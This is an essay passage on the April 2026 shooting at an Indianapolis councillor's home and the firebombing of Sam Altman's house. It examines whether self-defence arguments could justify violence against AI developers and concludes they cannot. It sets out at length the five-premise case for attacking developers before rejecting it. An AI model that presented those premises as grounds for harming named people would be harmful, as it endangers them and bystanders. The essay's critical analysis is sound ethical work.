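The activists who broke into the Bristol weapons factory meant to wreck machines, but one of them fractured a police sergeant's spine. In April 2026, attackers in two American cities went to people's homes. Anyone who rejects such attacks has to explain why nobody may use force to stop companies if they knowingly expose everyone to a serious chance of death, when a passer-by may use force to stop an attacker in the street.

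### The attacks of April 2026

Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April, someone fired repeatedly into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note that read "No data centers". Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre in his district, which a city commission had approved a few days earlier. He said at least 15 rounds were fired, according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*, while Abrams (2026) puts the number at 13 in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*. The bullets landed steps from the table where Gibson's eight-year-old son plays, Wu reports in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*. Police called the attack targeted but gave no details of a suspect. Residents had been protesting against the project for months because they feared it would add to the pollution from industry in their neighbourhood.

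At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a firebomb at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) alleges that he had travelled to the city to kill Altman. His alleged motive was a fear that AI would cause human extinction.

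Moreno-Gama faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. California prosecutors have also charged him with two counts of attempted murder, one of Altman and one of a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). In May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that his public defender, Diamond Ward, has called the case "a property crime at best". But attempted murder doesn't require an injury, so those charges depend largely on what he intended.

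At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment. Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were also looking for a woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout, and considered whether she was a co-conspirator, though such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

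Abrams sees an accelerating trend towards violence against technology. The two April attacks are weak evidence of such a trend, since they apparently arose from different grievances and nobody knows who fired the shots in Indianapolis. A local newspaper reported gunfire near Altman's home on 12 April as an apparent second attack on him, but OpenAI said the gunfire had nothing to do with him.

### The argument from self-defence

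Arridge defended sabotage by comparing oil companies to Bob, whose victim may break his finger to save her own arm. Applying the same reasoning to people who build AI takes five premises:

1. Developers of advanced AI are imposing a grave and unjust threat on everyone.
2. Some of the people responsible are liable to defensive harm, so that a necessary and proportionate harm would not wrong them.
3. Force is necessary, because no milder means would stop the threat in time.
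4. The force is proportionate and has a real prospect of making people safer.
5. A private person may judge for herself that the other premises are true, and act on her judgement.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. A high risk of extinction would do much to establish the first, but much less to establish the other four.

### The threat and the people responsible for it

Reasonable people, including specialists, still disagree about forecasts that AI will cause human extinction. If the danger doesn't exist, a person who attacks a developer over it has attacked somebody innocent. The law sometimes excuses such a mistake, but only if it was reasonable, as it might be when someone takes a realistic toy gun for a real one and strikes the man waving it.

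A defender of violence can answer that a threat may be unjust even if the harm is not certain. In the earlier example of the partly loaded revolver, the woman is surely allowed to knock the gun away. This answer becomes more convincing as the evidence of danger grows. Someone with good reason to put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent could fairly call the threat grave and unjust, so the case against violence can't depend only on doubts about the danger.

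Responsibility is harder to establish, because thousands of people share it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks people become liable by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if they are hardly to blame. In his example, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car, which heads for a pedestrian. The driver chose to drive, knowing that cars sometimes kill, so McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill him if she can't save herself any other way.

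On such a broad view, AI engineers could be liable to attack too, but so could investors and perhaps customers who pay for a subscription. It would be absurd to hold every ChatGPT subscriber liable to attack. Seth Lazar raised this problem for McMahan's account of war. If a small contribution to an unjust war is enough to make a person liable, many civilians are liable, but if a large contribution is required, many soldiers are not.

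A chief executive decides what the company builds and has far more responsibility than a junior engineer or a customer, but attacks on leaders also endanger other people. The guard named in the second attempted murder charge was protecting a house, and Gibson's son was at home in the middle of the night. A person is also liable only to harm that is necessary and proportionate, so an executive isn't liable to a useless attack, however responsible he is for the danger.

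### Whether force is necessary

Self-defence usually requires an imminent attack, and building a powerful AI system over months or years doesn't look like one. But imminence matters mainly as a sign that there is no time to try anything else. Suppose a kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill her in a week, and she can escape only by hitting him tonight. She is justified in hitting him, although the killing isn't imminent. Someone who fears superintelligence might argue that the last chance to stop it could also come long before it does any harm.

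The captive, however, knows what her kidnapper intends and that hitting him will free her, and she has nobody to call for help. Opponents of AI can turn to courts, legislatures, newspapers and a large part of the public. On the day of the shooting in Indianapolis, Maine's House of Representatives voted for a moratorium on data centres, which later narrowly failed.

Many people doubt that politics will protect them. Abrams cites surveys in which 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly and only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how it is developed and used. The companies have given them some reason for doubt. After the attack, Altman wrote that everyone has to work within the democratic process, though it is messy and slow. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the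 most powerful AI models.

A person who has lost faith in lawful politics can still use nonviolent methods. She could join a sit-in, help an employee expose a concealed danger, or support engineers who refuse to work. To establish the third premise, she would have to show that all these methods would clearly fail too.

### Whether an attack would make anyone safer

Disabling an attacker in the street usually ends the attack because he is carrying it out himself, but a company can replace its chief executive and continue its work. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues, and most of the staff threatened to leave. He returned within days, but the work would probably have continued at Microsoft if he had not. UnitedHealthcare, an American health insurer, named a new chief executive less than two months after a gunman killed the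 previous one in December 2024.

If an attack slowed one company, a less careful rival might overtake it, which is also a risk with sabotage. An attack could also give companies a reason to hide their work from outside researchers and make legislators reluctant to be seen agreeing with the attacker.

Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 others between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against modern technology. The dead were a computer shop owner, an advertising executive and a timber industry lobbyist. None of them controlled the development of technology, which continued as before.

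An attack meant to frighten others into leaving the industry needs a different justification from one meant to remove a particular person, because the victim suffers in order to send a message to other people. McMahan's driver is liable because stopping him stops the car, which does not justify hurting him as a warning to other drivers. Fear could also make AI development more dangerous, since engineers who already have doubts about the work might be the first to resign.

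### Who may decide to use force

The 17th-century English philosopher John Locke thought a traveller could kill a robber, because the law could not arrive in time to save the traveller's life. But he thought people should otherwise leave such judgements to a common authority, because they judge badly in their own case. Hobbes and Kant reached similar conclusions for different reasons. A company's work on AI goes on in public view for years, which gives the law time to act, so Locke's exception does not cover violence against the people doing that work.

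States have also failed to stop the danger, if there is one, so a defender of violence may ask why anyone should defer to them. Brennan's view of official permission gives that defender little help, because force against a private wrongdoer must still be necessary and likely to work. A legislature also has practical advantages over an individual, since it can hear the accused company's side, bind that company's rivals, and repeal a mistaken law.

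If private conviction were enough to justify violence, it would justify violence by both sides. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that some supporters of rapid AI development have called for violence against its opponents, on the theory that AI can cure disease and anyone who delays it is therefore a murderer. They could then justify attacking PauseAI with the same argument that others use to justify attacking OpenAI. When many people are considering an attack, the one who carries it out is also likely to be the one who most overestimates its benefits, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

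Some objections to violence become weaker if the risk of extinction is high, but others do not:

| Objection | Does it hold if the risk is high? |
|---|---|
| Specialists dispute the danger | Much less |
| No attack is imminent | Partly, because the last chance to act might come early |
| Thousands of people share responsibility | Yes for most staff, investors and bystanders, less for leaders |
| Lawful and milder means remain | Yes, unless they would clearly be too slow |
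| Others would replace the victim, or a rival would overtake | Yes |
| A private person may judge wrongly | Yes, and a mistake that raises the risk does more harm |

Ordinary self-defence would permit force in a hypothetical case that satisfied all five premises, in which one person is about to trigger a disaster, nobody else can intervene, and stopping him would certainly prevent it. No AI company's work resembles this case, because large teams build these systems over long periods and their competitors are doing the same. Someone who believes she has found a real one is much more likely to be mistaken than right.

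### Expecting extinction and rejecting violence

Mowshowitz thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, and he condemns private violence without exception. He quotes critics who find this incoherent. They say people who believed a few executives were about to cause human extinction would think it right to kill them, so those who condemn violence must be insincere or cowardly.

The critics assume that the first premise is enough. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and also thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, answered, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Many people who regard abortion as the killing of a child also condemn attacks on doctors, and few would conclude from this that their belief about abortion is insincere.

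Some critics also complain that people worried about AI usually call violence ineffective and seldom call it wrong. Mowshowitz replies that almost everyone already agrees it is immoral, so only its ineffectiveness needs explaining. He adds that violence would be wrong even if it worked. His rule allows no exceptions, which is stricter than the argument from self-defence requires. But a strict rule makes sense for someone who knows she may be angry, frightened or misled when she is most tempted to break it.

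Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, opposes private violence but wants governments to enforce a ban on dangerous AI. In a 2023 *Time* essay, he called for international limits on training powerful systems and said states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Opponents have described this as a call for violence and asked how he can accept an air strike but condemn a firebomb.

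An air strike could kill people just as a private attack could, but a government can announce a ban in advance and apply it to every company, so developers can avoid force by obeying. A ban that covered every developer would also stop rivals from overtaking a company that complied. A private attacker gives her victim no fair warning or hearing and does nothing to stop his competitors. Yudkowsky's position is therefore consistent, but it is easier to defend when a country enforces a law at home or a treaty that others have signed. If one country bombed another that had never agreed to a ban, its voters' approval would mean little to the people it bombed, and the strike might start a war.

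### Why most theories stop at injuring people

The writers on protest discussed earlier disagree about secrecy and property damage, but most of them reject attacks on people. Rawls argues that injuring someone undermines a protest's appeal to fellow citizens, while Delmas objects that it violates the victim's basic interests. Even Malm and Manson, who defend sabotage, limit their defense to attacks on property.

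All these limits account for the possibility that a protester is wrong. A company can reopen a door or replace a machine, but nobody can compensate a person who was killed because the protester was mistaken.

Some of the same writers allow exceptions where people are already suffering violent oppression and have no other protection. Rawls thought militant resistance could be justified in a thoroughly corrupt state, and Delmas defends the armed Deacons for Defense. Thoreau publicly defended John Brown, who in October 1859 attacked a federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, hoping to start a slave uprising. Many people admire the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944.

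Enslaved people could not vote, and the law treated them as property. Germans under Hitler had no free elections or independent courts. In both cases the victims were already suffering, so their defenders did not have to rely on a forecast. Americans who fear AI can vote and go to court, and the disaster they want to prevent may never happen.

Even these attacks went badly wrong. The first person Brown's men killed was Heyward Shepherd, a free Black railway worker. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and knew Brown well, had refused to join the raid because he expected it to fail. The 1944 bomb killed four people but not Hitler. If attacks against slavery and Nazism could kill the wrong people and fail, someone who attacks because of a disputed prediction about technology has much more reason to expect the same.

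### Who is responsible for an attack

Opponents of AI development quickly condemned the firebombing. PauseAI called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for" and wished Altman and his family safety. Anthony Aguirre, CEO of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called the attack "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). OpenAI said that nobody should face violence for working at any AI laboratory or taking any side in the debate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

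Others blamed people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. According to NonZero Newsletter, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher critical of PauseAI and Stop AI, read some of the suspect's online posts and concluded that such warnings had radicalised him over a long period. The newsletter also reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said putting such ideas out "does have consequences". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

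The posts are evidence that Moreno-Gama shared the fear, but they can't show how much it contributed to the attack he is charged with attempting, a charge he denies. If he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, the warnings may have given his illness a subject without causing it. PauseAI had little contact with him. He joined its public chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, and a moderator warned him about one of them, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026).

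Blaming the warnings themselves for the violence would also mean blaming Altman, who, Platformer recalls, once described advanced AI as perhaps "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A rule against frightening statements would prevent people from warning of a danger that turned out to be real.

Mowshowitz proposes a more careful standard. He thinks people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone should say so, because that is a claim about cause and effect. But they should stop calling developers "evil" or "murderers" and not say that the companies brought an attack on themselves. His distinction fits the argument from self-defence. Someone who warns of extinction claims only that there is a grave threat, whereas someone who calls a named person a mass murderer also suggests that this person deserves to be treated as an attacker.

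David Krueger came close to this line when he complained, in support of Wynd Kaufmyn, that AI companies were holding a gun to everyone's head. The image expresses a serious argument about consent, but everyone knows that a person may use force against someone holding a gun to her head. A speaker who uses such images isn't responsible for a stranger's crime, but she can foresee how some listeners might take them, and she can easily add why violence would be wrong and useless.

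Mowshowitz also criticises PauseAI for presenting itself after the attack as the peaceful path, which he thinks could inflame the situation. His criticism seems too harsh, because PauseAI was warning that people with no peaceful way to act on their fears may act alone. Abrams makes much the same case for democratic reform.

### What violence costs lawful protesters

Attacks make life harder for law-abiding people who share the attacker's concern. Indianapolis increased security at the council meeting Gibson attended the evening after the shooting. Holly Elmore told Fortune that PauseAI US vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages to avoid association with extreme views. These precautions are sensible, but they take time away from campaigning and may discourage newcomers. Mowshowitz reports that at least one person responded to the threat of violence by calling for an end to activism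 by non-experts, which would exclude most of the residents who have opposed data centres.

The federal prosecutor in San Francisco said he would treat the attack, an alleged attempt to kill, as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials. It would be more worrying if the authorities treated opposition to AI as a warning sign in itself. Abrams writes that, according to recent reporting, American law enforcement has begun monitoring local opposition to data centres as a potential threat to national security. Her account is second-hand, and "monitoring" could mean anything from reading public announcements to secretly collecting information about residents.

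Police have good reason to investigate a threat against a councillor, especially after someone has fired into a councillor's home, but they don't have the same reason to watch everyone who attends a planning meeting. Abrams recommends that police look narrowly for signs of violent intent while politicians respond to the public's concerns. The FBI's record under COINTELPRO is a good reason to insist on that limit. Residents who expect the police to record their names may stay away from meetings where they could still persuade a council to refuse permission.
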